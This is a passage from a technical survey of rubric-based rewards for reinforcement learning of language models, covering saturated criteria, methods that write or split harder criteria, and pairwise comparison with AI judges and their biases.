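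FADE still has little data at the start of training. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) fills that gap by having a smaller model answer every problem 16 times before training begins. The smaller model's success rate on each problem serves as a first estimate for the larger model and counts as much as about four real observations. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with these estimates, 55% fewer groups had uniform results in the first ten steps than when every problem started with the same estimate, but final accuracy was about the same.

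Combined with DAPO, the estimates reduced the number of answers the policy had to generate by 10.6%, from 8,256 to 7,381, with equal accuracy on a test of 500 problems. The smaller model first had to generate 4,000 answers. Those take less compute, but the method is probably most useful to developers who train on the same problems several times.

### Skipped prompts and excellent answers

All of these results come from mathematics, where it makes sense to move on from a problem once the policy solves it every time. Full marks on a rubric are a weaker reason to move on, because responses that earn them may still differ in quality.

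Applying DAPO's rule to rubric scores would discard the two answers about the girl's eye because they tied under the original rubric. Training would continue on prompts where the policy still makes mistakes that the rubric can detect. The share of useful groups would rise, but the rubric would be no better at judging excellent answers, and the policy would train less on the prompts where it produces them.

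Prompt selection can also keep the wrong groups, because a filter that checks only for unequal scores keeps a group even when a judge mistake caused the difference. In the earlier example of a batch with 64 prompts, about 20 groups showed such false differences. Dynamic sampling, which replaces tied groups until the batch is full, raises the number to about 25.

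## Writing harder criteria as the model improves

If none of a rubric's criteria is hard enough for the best responses, a developer has to write new ones. The ten-criterion rubric described earlier provides only 0.63 total information at θ = 2. Five more criteria with a difficulty of 2 and the same discrimination, a = 1.5, would each add 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56 at that level, raising the total to 3.44.

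| Quality θ | Information, ten criteria | Information, fifteen criteria | Standard error, ten criteria | Standard error, fifteen criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.49 | 5.00 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 3.87 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 3.44 | 1.26 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.83 | 2.58 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 5.43 | 1.36 |

The new criteria hardly matter for average responses, but they cut the standard error at θ = 2 from 1.26 to 0.54. When one response is at θ = 3 and the other at θ = 2, the better one now scores higher 81% of the time instead of 24%. Ties fall from 71% to 13%, and the worse response scores higher 6% of the time, about as often as before. The benefit is temporary, because once the policy reaches θ = 4, the longer rubric is slightly less precise than the original was at θ = 2.

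### Hard for the right reason

A low pass rate doesn't show that a criterion measures quality. Suppose the five new criteria asked for things unrelated to quality, such as particular phrases, and each response had an even chance of including each one. Responses at θ = 2 would pass them as often as they pass the useful criteria. Ties between responses at θ = 2 and θ = 3 would still fall from 71% to 23%, but the better response would lead only 43% of the time and the worse one 34%. A developer who tracked only pass rates and ties would see an improvement with either set of criteria.

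A criterion can be hard for the wrong reason. Its wording may be vague, so that the judge decides almost at random, or it may demand a detail that most experts would leave out. Such criteria have low discrimination, meaning that they agree poorly with the other criteria in the rubric. But discrimination isn't a complete test, because the other criteria may all reward thoroughness instead of quality, so evidence that a criterion is hard for the right reason has to come from outside the rubric.

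A criterion can also be too hard. With a = 1.5, nearly every response at θ = 2 fails a criterion with a difficulty of 4, so the criterion's information at that level is 0.10, the same as for a criterion with a difficulty of 0.

### Comparing two strong responses

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues implies that ranking errors among the best responses do the most harm. To find hard criteria, they compare strong responses. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then gets the rubric and two responses, with a note that the rubric doesn't differentiate well enough between high-quality responses, and can add, rewrite, split or delete criteria. In the repeated version, each round scores a pool of responses with the current rubric and compares the two top scorers, so later rounds concentrate on responses the rubric still can't separate.

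The urgent-imaging criterion came from this process. The revision expanded the rubric for the girl's eye from nine criteria to twelve, but only two of the three additions separated the answers: urgent imaging, worth two points, and noting that the clot can affect other cranial nerves, worth one. The higher-scoring answer printed in the paper names only one cranial nerve, so unless that version is shortened, the judge may have awarded the cranial-nerve point by mistake. The third addition, worth three points, requires the answer to avoid a wrong primary diagnosis. It was saturated from the start, since it largely repeats the first criterion and both answers pass it.

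To test whether such revisions improve training, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using rubrics from five procedures. One procedure used the prompt alone. Two compared a single pair of responses, either "good" ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two compared four pairs of great responses, drawn either from Gemini 2.5 Pro or from 16 leading models. During training, GPT-4.1 mini checked responses against the criteria. Most prompt sets had 5,000 training prompts, but the finance set had 1,147.

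GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. The table shows how often the trained model won, its score on HealthBench, and how often the rubric's ranking of a pair of responses matched GPT-4.1's. The strong pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the weak pairs from the untrained base model.

| Rubric | General wins | Health wins | Finance wins | HealthBench | Strong pairs | Weak pairs |
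|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 30.0 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 29.1 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 31.6 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 33.5 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 35.1 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Better responses produced more useful rubrics. Comparing one pair of good responses raised accuracy on pairs of strong responses by about two points, while comparing one pair of great responses raised it by more than five. The great pair improved accuracy on pairs of weak responses by almost nothing, as one would expect if it mostly led to harder criteria.

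The changes in wording were less distinct. Zhang and colleagues sorted the revisions into 21 types, and most types came about equally often from good and great pairs. Corrections of plain errors came more often from good pairs (67% to 33%), and splits of a complex criterion into parts came somewhat more often from great pairs (56% to 44%).

Fine-tuning the base model on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, a simpler method than training with refined rubrics, gave win rates of 35.9% on general prompts and 25.8% on health prompts. This beat training with the prompt-only rubrics and roughly matched training with rubrics refined with one great pair. Only the rubrics refined with four pairs did clearly better.

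In longer runs on health and finance prompts, models trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics from a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained with rubrics from four diverse pairs declined much later, so harder criteria delayed over-optimization but didn't prevent it.

### Why accuracy on strong pairs stayed below half

The best refined rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 49.2% of strong pairs, with ties counted as errors. If a quarter of the pairs tied, the rubric would have ordered about 66% of the others correctly. If none tied, it would have been slightly worse than guessing. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, or to tell how much of the nine-point improvement came from breaking ties.

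Several other causes could keep the figure low. Two answers from the same strong model may be close in quality, so range restriction would lower agreement even without a ceiling. GPT-4.1's choices between close answers are partly random, so no rubric could match all of them. The new criteria also came from comparing answers by leading models, while the test pairs came from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. If both Qwen answers fail a criterion that separated two Gemini answers, the pair still ties.

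Rubrics from four Gemini pairs had the highest accuracy on strong pairs, but rubrics from four diverse pairs led to better models on every prompt set. The simplest explanation is chance. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, and the two figures differ by only 1.3 points. Most of the win-rate differences are also about a point or less, though the gap on health prompts is three points.

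Diverse pairs could also have a real advantage. They gave slightly higher accuracy on weak pairs, and the policy starts out writing weak responses. Razin and colleagues showed that a rubric's effect also depends on reward variance. The effect depends too on how accurate the rubric is on the policy's own responses, which change during training. Criteria from 16 models may cover more of the ways those responses differ.

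### One model as writer and judge

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which trained model won. Zhang and colleagues chose this design, following Gao and colleagues' use of a gold reward model. If the rubric writer and the judge had different preferences, a poor result could reflect that difference instead of a poor refinement method. But with this design, a higher win rate shows only that the rubric captured more of GPT-4.1's preferences.

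One of their experiments illustrates the risk. They trained a conventional reward model on GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of the base model's responses, and a second one that also used pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The policy trained with the second reward model had a higher win rate on health prompts (30.7% against 26.8%), but its HealthBench score didn't change. Rubric refinement raised both measures. HealthBench's criteria come from physicians, so the HealthBench gain is better evidence that the new criteria reflect more than GPT-4.1's preferences.

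Judges may also favor their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias on HealthBench even though the judges used explicit criteria. Gemma judges tended to overrate other Gemma models, and the small Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points. Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own answers or their family's. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no clear self-preference between judges from two model families, but it had only one model per family, so it couldn't rule out the bias in general. In Zhang and colleagues' final comparisons, GPT-4.1 judged only Qwen models, so it had no answers of its own to favor. The bias could enter earlier, because an OpenAI judge's scores determined which responses to compare, and six of the 16 models in the diverse pool also came from OpenAI.

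*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the refinement method with a different rubric writer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on nine sets of response pairs with known preferences. Rubrics written from the prompt alone ordered 70.1% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half, and refined rubrics ordered 74.0%. Refinement helped on six sets, most on reasoning, where accuracy rose from 54% to 68%. It lowered accuracy on coding, safety and difficult chat prompts by one to three points. The pairs cover a wide range of quality, so this test supports the method in general but not specifically for top responses.

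They also trained three Qwen models with each kind of rubric and had GPT-4.1 compare the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. Refined rubrics gave higher win rates than prompt-only ones for all three models, by 3.8, 7.1 and 0.8 points. After a correction for answer length, the advantages were 4.7, 1.7 and 0.2 points, so most of the second model's apparent gain came from longer answers.

### Replacing saturated criteria during training

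Rubrics written before training eventually saturate, however good the responses used to write them. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces saturated criteria while the policy trains. Its main task is writing video scripts, where a request allows many plots but the scenes still have to make sense together. After the judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, scores a group of eight scripts, the system finds the criteria on which all eight received full marks. GPT-5.4 replaces up to three of these with criteria aimed at differences between the scripts, and the judge scores the same scripts again before the policy update. All other criteria and scores stay the same, and a new criterion can earn no more points than the one it replaces.

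In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story earned full marks for including every requested element. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explains the earlier events. One script got zero because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained. Another kept full marks because its ending accounted for the clues.

Saturation was common. In one full run on all three types of video, the system replaced criteria in 3,336 of about 10,700 groups. The share of initial criteria that had saturated at least once grew throughout training, and grew faster toward the end. Replacement gave the scripts different scores in 78.2% of cases. Tian and colleagues also tracked 846 new criteria that had lowered at least one script's score and reappeared unchanged in the second pass through the prompts. By then, 24.5% of them had saturated too.

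The benefit looks smaller on new scripts. Tian and colleagues took 940 replacements from the first pass and scored new scripts with both the old and the new criteria. At the end of that pass, the new criteria gave different scores within 53% of groups. The old criteria had all been saturated when the system replaced them, but in 44% of groups at least one script now fell short of full marks on them. By the end of training, the figures had fallen to 43% and 34%. Many criteria had evidently saturated only by chance in one group of eight, so replacing them discarded requirements that the policy still sometimes missed.

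One remedy is to deactivate criteria instead of deleting them. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which improves the software around AI agents, deactivates a criterion when the failures it checks for disappear and can reactivate it if they return.

RARE still improved the scripts. Averaged over four training runs per type of video, its best version scored 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. That version prompted GPT-5.4 to write criteria that target flaws, while prompting it to describe desirable qualities gave 74.0. Criteria about flaws more often separated the current scripts and were less likely to saturate later. Tian and colleagues suggest that these criteria also leave the policy free to fix a flaw in its own way.

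GPT-5.4 wrote the replacement criteria and did the final scoring, so the shared-taste problem applies here too. But Claude Sonnet 5 and human raters also preferred the RARE scripts in blind comparisons. Five computer science doctoral students compared 60 pairs, each rated three times, and the majority favored RARE in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric in 13. The students hadn't written the criteria, so they were a more independent check than GPT-5.4, but they weren't screenwriters.

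The cleanest test of an update used a simpler version of the system, in which all prompts for a type of video share one rubric and GPT-5.4 occasionally revises it. At the first revision, Tian and colleagues split training into two branches from the same checkpoint, with the same data order and random state. One branch kept the old rubric and the other used the new one. The updated branch led by an average of 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. It scored higher in all three types of video, so the new rubric itself seems to have helped. But the gain was small and the period short, and the revision could also change criteria that weren't saturated, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of replacing saturated ones.

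### Splitting a criterion within its weight

*RuACT* (2026) keeps each saturated criterion and adds finer ones beneath it. During ordinary GRPO training of Qwen3-4B on medical prompts, every response in the group satisfied the criterion in 35.7% of about 123,000 checks, and every response failed it in another 25.2%. An independent AI judge that scored the responses on a continuous scale still found differences in quality for 71% of a sample of saturated criteria.

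For a saturated criterion, a language model proposes up to five narrower "child" criteria. It sees only the prompt and the original criterion, so it can't tailor the children to one response. The system keeps up to three children that some current responses pass and others fail. The original and its children then share the original weight:

$$\frac{w}{Z}\left[(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k\right]$$

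Here w is the original criterion's weight, Z the total weight of the rubric, s the verdict on the original, and s₁ to s_m the verdicts on its m children. The parameter λ, set to 0.5, is the share of w assigned to the children. In a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, a response that satisfies the original and one of two children earns 0.075 of the total reward instead of 0.1.

This fixed budget stops a few refinements on one topic from outweighing a separate requirement, such as an emergency warning. It protects less well when the responses tie on everything else. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a difference in one child criterion then has as much effect as a difference in a whole essential criterion.

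The system rejects most proposed child criteria. Of 93,523 candidates, 64% got the same verdict for all eight responses. The share that every response satisfied rose from 43% to 54% during training, so criteria written without looking at the responses become easier for an improving policy to meet.

To test whether the children track quality, the researchers collected 300 new groups of responses and had an independent AI judge rate them.

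| Scoring | Pairs with different scores | Agreement with the judge, ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With matched children | 88.9% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled children | 90.4% | 53.6% |

Shuffled children separated the most pairs but made the ranking worse than having no children. Separation is therefore easy to create and is not evidence of quality.

Matched children did better, but their distinctions were still noisy. They gave different scores to another 23% of pairs and raised agreement by three points. If the order of the other pairs didn't change, they agreed with the judge on roughly 63% of the newly separated pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The original criteria were about as accurate on the pairs they separated.

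One published example shows a source of the noise. The prompt asks which muscles take part in breathing out, and all eight responses correctly mention the abdominal muscles. One child criterion requires the response to explain that the transversus abdominis, a deep abdominal muscle, compresses the contents of the abdomen to raise the pressure inside. A response that described the muscle as increasing abdominal pressure and "helping push the diaphragm up" passed, while two that described it as increasing abdominal pressure and "assisting in expelling air" failed. This difference in wording hardly makes the first answer better than the other two.

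In training, splitting saturated criteria raised Qwen3-4B's average over four medical and scientific benchmarks from 56.5 with ordinary GRPO to 57.3. Simply reweighting the existing criteria gave the same average. The complete system, which also teaches the policy to meet criteria that every response fails, reached 59.1, so most of its gain didn't come from splitting alone.

### Criteria that predict correct answers

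In mathematics, a system can check new criteria against known answers. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), one model both solves problems and writes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate, fixed model checks whether each solution meets them. A criterion counts as valid if some solutions pass and others fail, and if passing correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer. Only valid criteria affect the reward for solving problems. The model also earns a reward equal to the share of its criteria that are valid, which gives it an incentive to replace those that every solution passes.

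That incentive seems to work. With it, the criteria became more correlated with correct answers during training and harder to satisfy, while without it the correlation stayed flat and the criteria became easier to satisfy. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, the full method raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 46.9% to 48.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.1% to 42.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

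Sheng and colleagues also trained a model with only the rubric reward. Its accuracy still improved, while random rewards didn't help. These results show that the criteria contain useful information, but not that they work without known answers, because correctness determines which criteria are valid.

The threshold of 0.2 is lenient. If four of eight solutions are correct and four satisfy a criterion unrelated to correctness, the correlation exceeds 0.2 by chance 24% of the time. The reward for valid criteria favors those that pass repeatedly, which limits the damage over many problems, but individual useless criteria will often pass.

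This check also stops working when all solutions are correct, which is when a rubric is most needed. Correctness then doesn't vary, so no criterion can predict it and none can qualify. The method can find habits that separate right answers from wrong ones, but it can't determine which of two correct solutions is better. Sheng and colleagues tested it only on problems with checkable answers and left open-ended tasks for future work.

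### Evidence that a new criterion tracks quality

All of these methods can find criteria that separate responses, but they differ in how they link that separation to quality. *SERPO* (2026), for example, stores stronger and weaker responses to each prompt and favors criteria that score the stronger ones higher. Criteria that give the stored responses equal scores or reverse their order become candidates for removal. The method therefore depends on how accurately the responses were first sorted into stronger and weaker.

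In the *Rubric Armor* method, one AI agent writes a response that satisfies every current criterion but has a serious defect. A quality judge confirms the defect, and another agent revises the rubric. The revised rubric must give the flawed response a lower score. A final review checks that the other valid criteria remain intact.

| Source | Requirement for a new criterion | Evidence about quality |
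|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | None beyond the writer's instructions | An AI model's comparison of two strong responses |
| Tian and colleagues | Valid scores for the current responses | An AI model's account of flaws in those responses |
| *RuACT* | Separates the current responses | Its link to the original criterion |
| Sheng and colleagues | Separates solutions and predicts correctness | Known correct answers |
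| *SERPO* | Scores stronger stored responses higher | The earlier sorting of those responses |
| Yang and colleagues | Lowers a flawed response's score | A confirmed defect |

Known correct answers are the strongest evidence in the table, but they are unavailable for most tasks that need rubrics. A confirmed defect is probably the next best, because it is easier to verify that a response contains a factual error than to decide which of two good responses is better. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the full method ordered 77.1% of labeled pairs correctly, three percentage points more than Zhang and colleagues' refinement. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking agent described possible defects without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote responses without deliberate defects. The average number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

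But the same Gemini model played every role, including the quality judge, so neither the attack nor the confirmation would catch a defect that the model can't recognize. The method also looks for flaws that substantially lower quality, so it can stop a bad response from getting full marks but helps little in ranking two responses without such flaws.

Tian and colleagues also tested a method that relies mainly on separation, adapted from an earlier system called RLER. It adds new criteria for each prompt and keeps those whose scores vary most. Its scripts averaged 70.4, below the 72.0 for rubrics that never changed. RLER differs from RARE in other ways too, but this result is consistent with the result for the shuffled children in *RuACT*.

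More specific wording is also weak evidence that criteria separate responses better. In RACE, the share of criteria that name a concrete expected value rose from 10% to 18% during training. That should make verdicts easier to check, but it doesn't directly measure how well the criteria separate responses.

Direct evidence about a single criterion is hard to collect. If a criterion orders 63% of pairs correctly, a developer needs about 110 independent comparisons by a trusted judge to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level. A group of eight rollouts contains only 28 pairs, and they aren't independent because each response appears in seven of them. The developer can therefore test whether a method for writing criteria works on average across many prompts, but usually can't verify the criterion that decides which of two excellent responses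 gets the higher reward.

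## Comparing top responses with each other

Two responses that satisfy every criterion get the same score, but a judge that sees them side by side can still prefer one, because a comparison has no maximum score. However, each comparison gives little information, so it takes many to separate responses close in quality.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers fit reward models using the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It has the same form as Rasch's model, with a second response in place of the test item. The chance P that one response beats another, and the information P(1 − P) from one comparison, therefore depend only on the difference in quality between the two responses. The better response wins 73% of the time whether the two are at θ = 1 and θ = 0 or at θ = 3 and θ = 2.

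With ties broken at random, the ten-criterion rubric described earlier picks the better response about 90% of the time for the lower pair but only about 60% of the time for the higher pair. A single comparison is therefore less accurate than the rubric for average responses but more accurate for excellent ones.

These figures assume that the judge has a discrimination of 1 at every level of quality. Although the model has no ceiling, a judge can have one. If the judge can't recognize what makes one excellent answer better than another, its discrimination falls toward zero at the top and its choices there approach chance.

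To turn choices into scores, a developer looks for the values of θ that make the observed choices most probable. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the amount of data this takes depends partly on how well the comparisons connect the responses. If four strong responses are compared only with each other, and so are four weak ones, the outcomes don't show how far apart the two groups are in quality. A response that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because the outcomes show that it is the best but not by how much.

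Some preferences don't fit the model. A judge might prefer answer A to B for its advice on imaging, B to C for its explanation, and C to A for its brevity. No three scores can reproduce all three choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Pairs of excellent responses have little influence on that fit if they are rare.

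### The cost of separating close responses

A single comparison provides the most information about the quality gap between two responses when they are equally good, but a small gap is still hard to detect. The table shows how many independent comparisons it takes for the majority to favor the better response with 95% probability.

| Gap in quality | Better response wins one comparison | Information from one comparison | Comparisons needed |
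|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | about 42 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | about 270 |

Halving a small quality gap between two responses roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to tell which is better. If quality follows a bell curve, two random responses from the starting model's top tenth differ by 0.44 standard deviations on average, and detecting a gap of that size requires about 55 comparisons. A judge with twice the discrimination would need about a quarter as many.

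Repeated calls to the same AI judge aren't independent comparisons. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Extra calls helped, but by less and less. The majority is also only the judge's most common answer, which may be wrong.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between votes within juries from one model family at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Under the paper's statistical model, a jury with a correlation of 0.7 and a single-vote accuracy of 73% would reach only about 74% accuracy, however many votes it took.

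Mixing judges helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found only 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes in a panel of nine judges from seven families. Treating dependent votes as independent can create false findings. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 1,000 votes on 100 pairs gave a significant result (z = 2.03) when the test treated every vote as independent, but not when it treated each pair as one observation (z = 1.52).

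### Essays marked singly and in pairs

In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) tested whether AI judges grade student essays better by comparing them in pairs. Each of five models compared 5,000 sampled pairs in both orders. Conflicting verdicts on a pair counted as a tie. A small neural network then learned from these outcomes to score essays.

The table compares this method with an existing one in which the model marks each essay separately on several traits. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with human marks and 0 for chance agreement. ASAP contains school essays, and TOEFL11 contains essays by learners of English.

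| Judge | ASAP, separate marks | ASAP, comparisons | TOEFL11, separate marks | TOEFL11, comparisons | TOEFL11 verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 17% |

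Comparisons did better in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Mistral on TOEFL11, where reversing the order of the essays changed about half of its verdicts.

Part of the gain comes from the neural network, which also takes a numerical representation of each essay's text as input. With the same GPT-4o verdicts, it beat an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit at every number of comparisons tested. The method also stretches its scores to fill the whole range of marks, which can raise kappa without improving the ranking. The results cover essays of all qualities, and TOEFL11 has only three levels (low, medium and high), so it can't show whether comparisons separate the best essays from one another.

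### Choosing pairs for a reward model

Developers can also use comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores responses one at a time. Since people's time is expensive, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, studied which pairs to have them label. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of *features*, the numbers in the reward model's last layer before its output. The information about the weights is then a matrix:

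$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1}-\Phi_{i,2})^{\top}$$

Here Φ contains a response's features, and p is the predicted chance that the first response in pair i wins. A pair is useful when its outcome is uncertain and its two responses have clearly different features. Two nearly identical responses have even odds, but comparing them provides almost no information about the weights.

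The best pairs for training a reward model are not always the closest ones, even though a comparison measures a pair's gap most precisely when the two responses are equally good. With a single feature, the most informative pair has a gap of 2.4, at which the better response wins 92% of the time.

Shen and colleagues recommend *D-optimal design*, which picks the set of pairs with the largest determinant of this matrix. This minimizes the volume of the region that probably contains the true weights. They compared eight selection methods on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used a strong reward model in place of human annotators.

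D-optimal design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account did best and varied least between runs. With the same number of labels, they ranked 500 responses per prompt more accurately than the other methods did, and the response they scored highest was better. The second result is direct evidence about the top of the scale, though only as measured by the reward model that supplied the labels. Labeling in small batches and retraining after each one also helped.

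### Selected pairs can expose a judge's bias

An AI judge can label pairs cheaply, but selecting informative pairs can increase the average bias in its labels. Suppose a judge overstates the longer answer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points in close pairs and understates it by 10 points in clear-cut ones. In a random sample with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel on average. If 80% of the selected pairs are close, the judge overstates the longer answer's chance by an average of 6 points.

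Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, derive this effect in general. Let δ be the judge's error on a pair and X the difference in the responses' features. The bias in the selected sample is

$$b_{\text{selected}} = b_{\text{random}} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\omega - 1)\,\delta X\big]$$

where the average is over random pairs and ω is how many times as often the method selects a pair as random sampling would. Checking the judge on a random sample doesn't reveal the second term.

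Their remedy is to model human preferences and the judge's bias together, using some human labels, and to choose pairs that distinguish the two. A pair counts for less if better quality and stronger bias would change the judge's verdict in the same way. With one quality feature and one bias feature correlated at 0.9, judge labels alone provide only 19% of the information about quality that they appear to.

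The method also gives more weight to errors that would change the trained policy. It calculates these weights from the responses that the optimal policy under a KL penalty would write, so it focuses measurement on the responses that training favors.

Du and colleagues tested the method on human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot replies, and used labels from 17 AI judges. *Regret* is the loss from optimizing a policy for the learned reward instead of a reference reward. They fitted the reference reward to a separate set of human choices.

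| Selection of pairs | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Predicted odds closest to even | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes was worse than collecting no new labels. Judge bias may not be the only reason, since this rule also ignores how much the features differ. D-optimal design had half the regret of random selection, and adjusting for bias reduced it by another 19%. But these methods barely improved predictions of human choices, so most of the evidence for them depends on the reference reward.

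The adjustment also needs data about the judge's bias. Du and colleagues learned the form of that bias from 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both human and AI labels. In a simulation with little such data, a simpler design that ignored the bias when choosing pairs did better.

### One criterion at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) uses comparisons directly as the training reward. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of responses in a rollout group on one criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent. A response's reward for that criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest.

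This reward can't saturate, because the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the responses become. But the judge has to pick a winner even when two responses are equally good. If it picks winners at random among eight equal responses, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.19. By comparison, the win rate of a response one unit better than seven equal rivals would exceed theirs by only 0.26 on average. Forced comparisons therefore give the eight equal responses a false signal where a saturated rubric would give none. Training without dividing by the standard deviation doesn't shrink these false differences.

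Motwani and colleagues also calculate what the policy could gain from the judge's choices. If Δ is the gap in quality between two responses and q is the chance that the judge picks the better one, keeping the judge's choice raises expected quality by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\big]$$

With a gap of 0.4 and a judge that is right 60% of the time, the gain is 0.04. It disappears if the responses become equally good or if the judge can no longer tell them apart.

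They argue for judging criteria separately because a comparison of overall quality dilutes each one. A criterion with weight α contributes only α times the gap between the responses on that criterion, so the comparison gives roughly α² times as much information about that gap as a separate comparison would. With ten equally weighted criteria, an overall comparison gives about a hundredth as much information about originality, for instance, as a comparison on originality alone.

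The advantage is much smaller for overall quality. Comparing two responses on all ten criteria takes ten calls to the judge. If the judge is as discriminating on single criteria as on overall quality, those calls give about as much information about the overall gap as ten independent overall comparisons. Separate criteria are mainly useful for showing the policy what to improve. They may also produce more independent verdicts than asking the same overall question ten times.

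The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on fiction writing and medical conversations. The fiction column shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's, and the last column shows the improvement on HealthBench.

| Introduction of criteria | Reward | Fiction wins | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the start | Single-response scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All from the start | Comparisons | 69.6% | Not reported |
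| Gradually | Single-response scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Gradually | Comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons raised the win rate for fiction by 12 to 18 points but added little on HealthBench. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can score medical criteria reliably without a comparison because many of them, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, are easy to check. Criteria for fiction are more subjective.

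The fiction test's 280 comparisons covered only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times. If the repeated verdicts on a pair mostly agree, a win rate of 74% has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The full method also did better on average over five training runs, at about 75% compared with 55% to 65% for single-response scores. In 70.5% of comparisons, three professional annotators preferred its stories to the starting model's, but they didn't compare them with stories from the other training methods.

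Comparisons didn't prevent over-optimization either. When models trained on a single criterion for 200 steps, they kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked around step 100 and then declined. The method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps.

The number of comparisons grows quickly with group size. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons, while scoring each response separately on the same criteria would take 104 verdicts. With 16 responses, the figures are 1,560 and 208. Motwani and colleagues suggest tournaments that pair responses with similar records, which would need far fewer comparisons.

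### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

Exam researchers have found a problem with such tournaments. In *adaptive comparative judgment*, experts compare students' work in pairs, and software uses earlier results to match pieces of similar quality. Studies often reported that this method was more reliable than conventional marking and needed fewer comparisons than random pairing. The usual measure of reliability, *scale separation reliability*, estimates the share of score variation that reflects true differences.

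Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate this statistic, which exceeded 0.8 even for random data. This is probably because a piece that wins its first comparisons by luck is then paired with other winners. If it beats them too, it is rated higher still, and it is seldom compared with the weaker work that could expose the error, so luck is mistaken for a large difference in quality.

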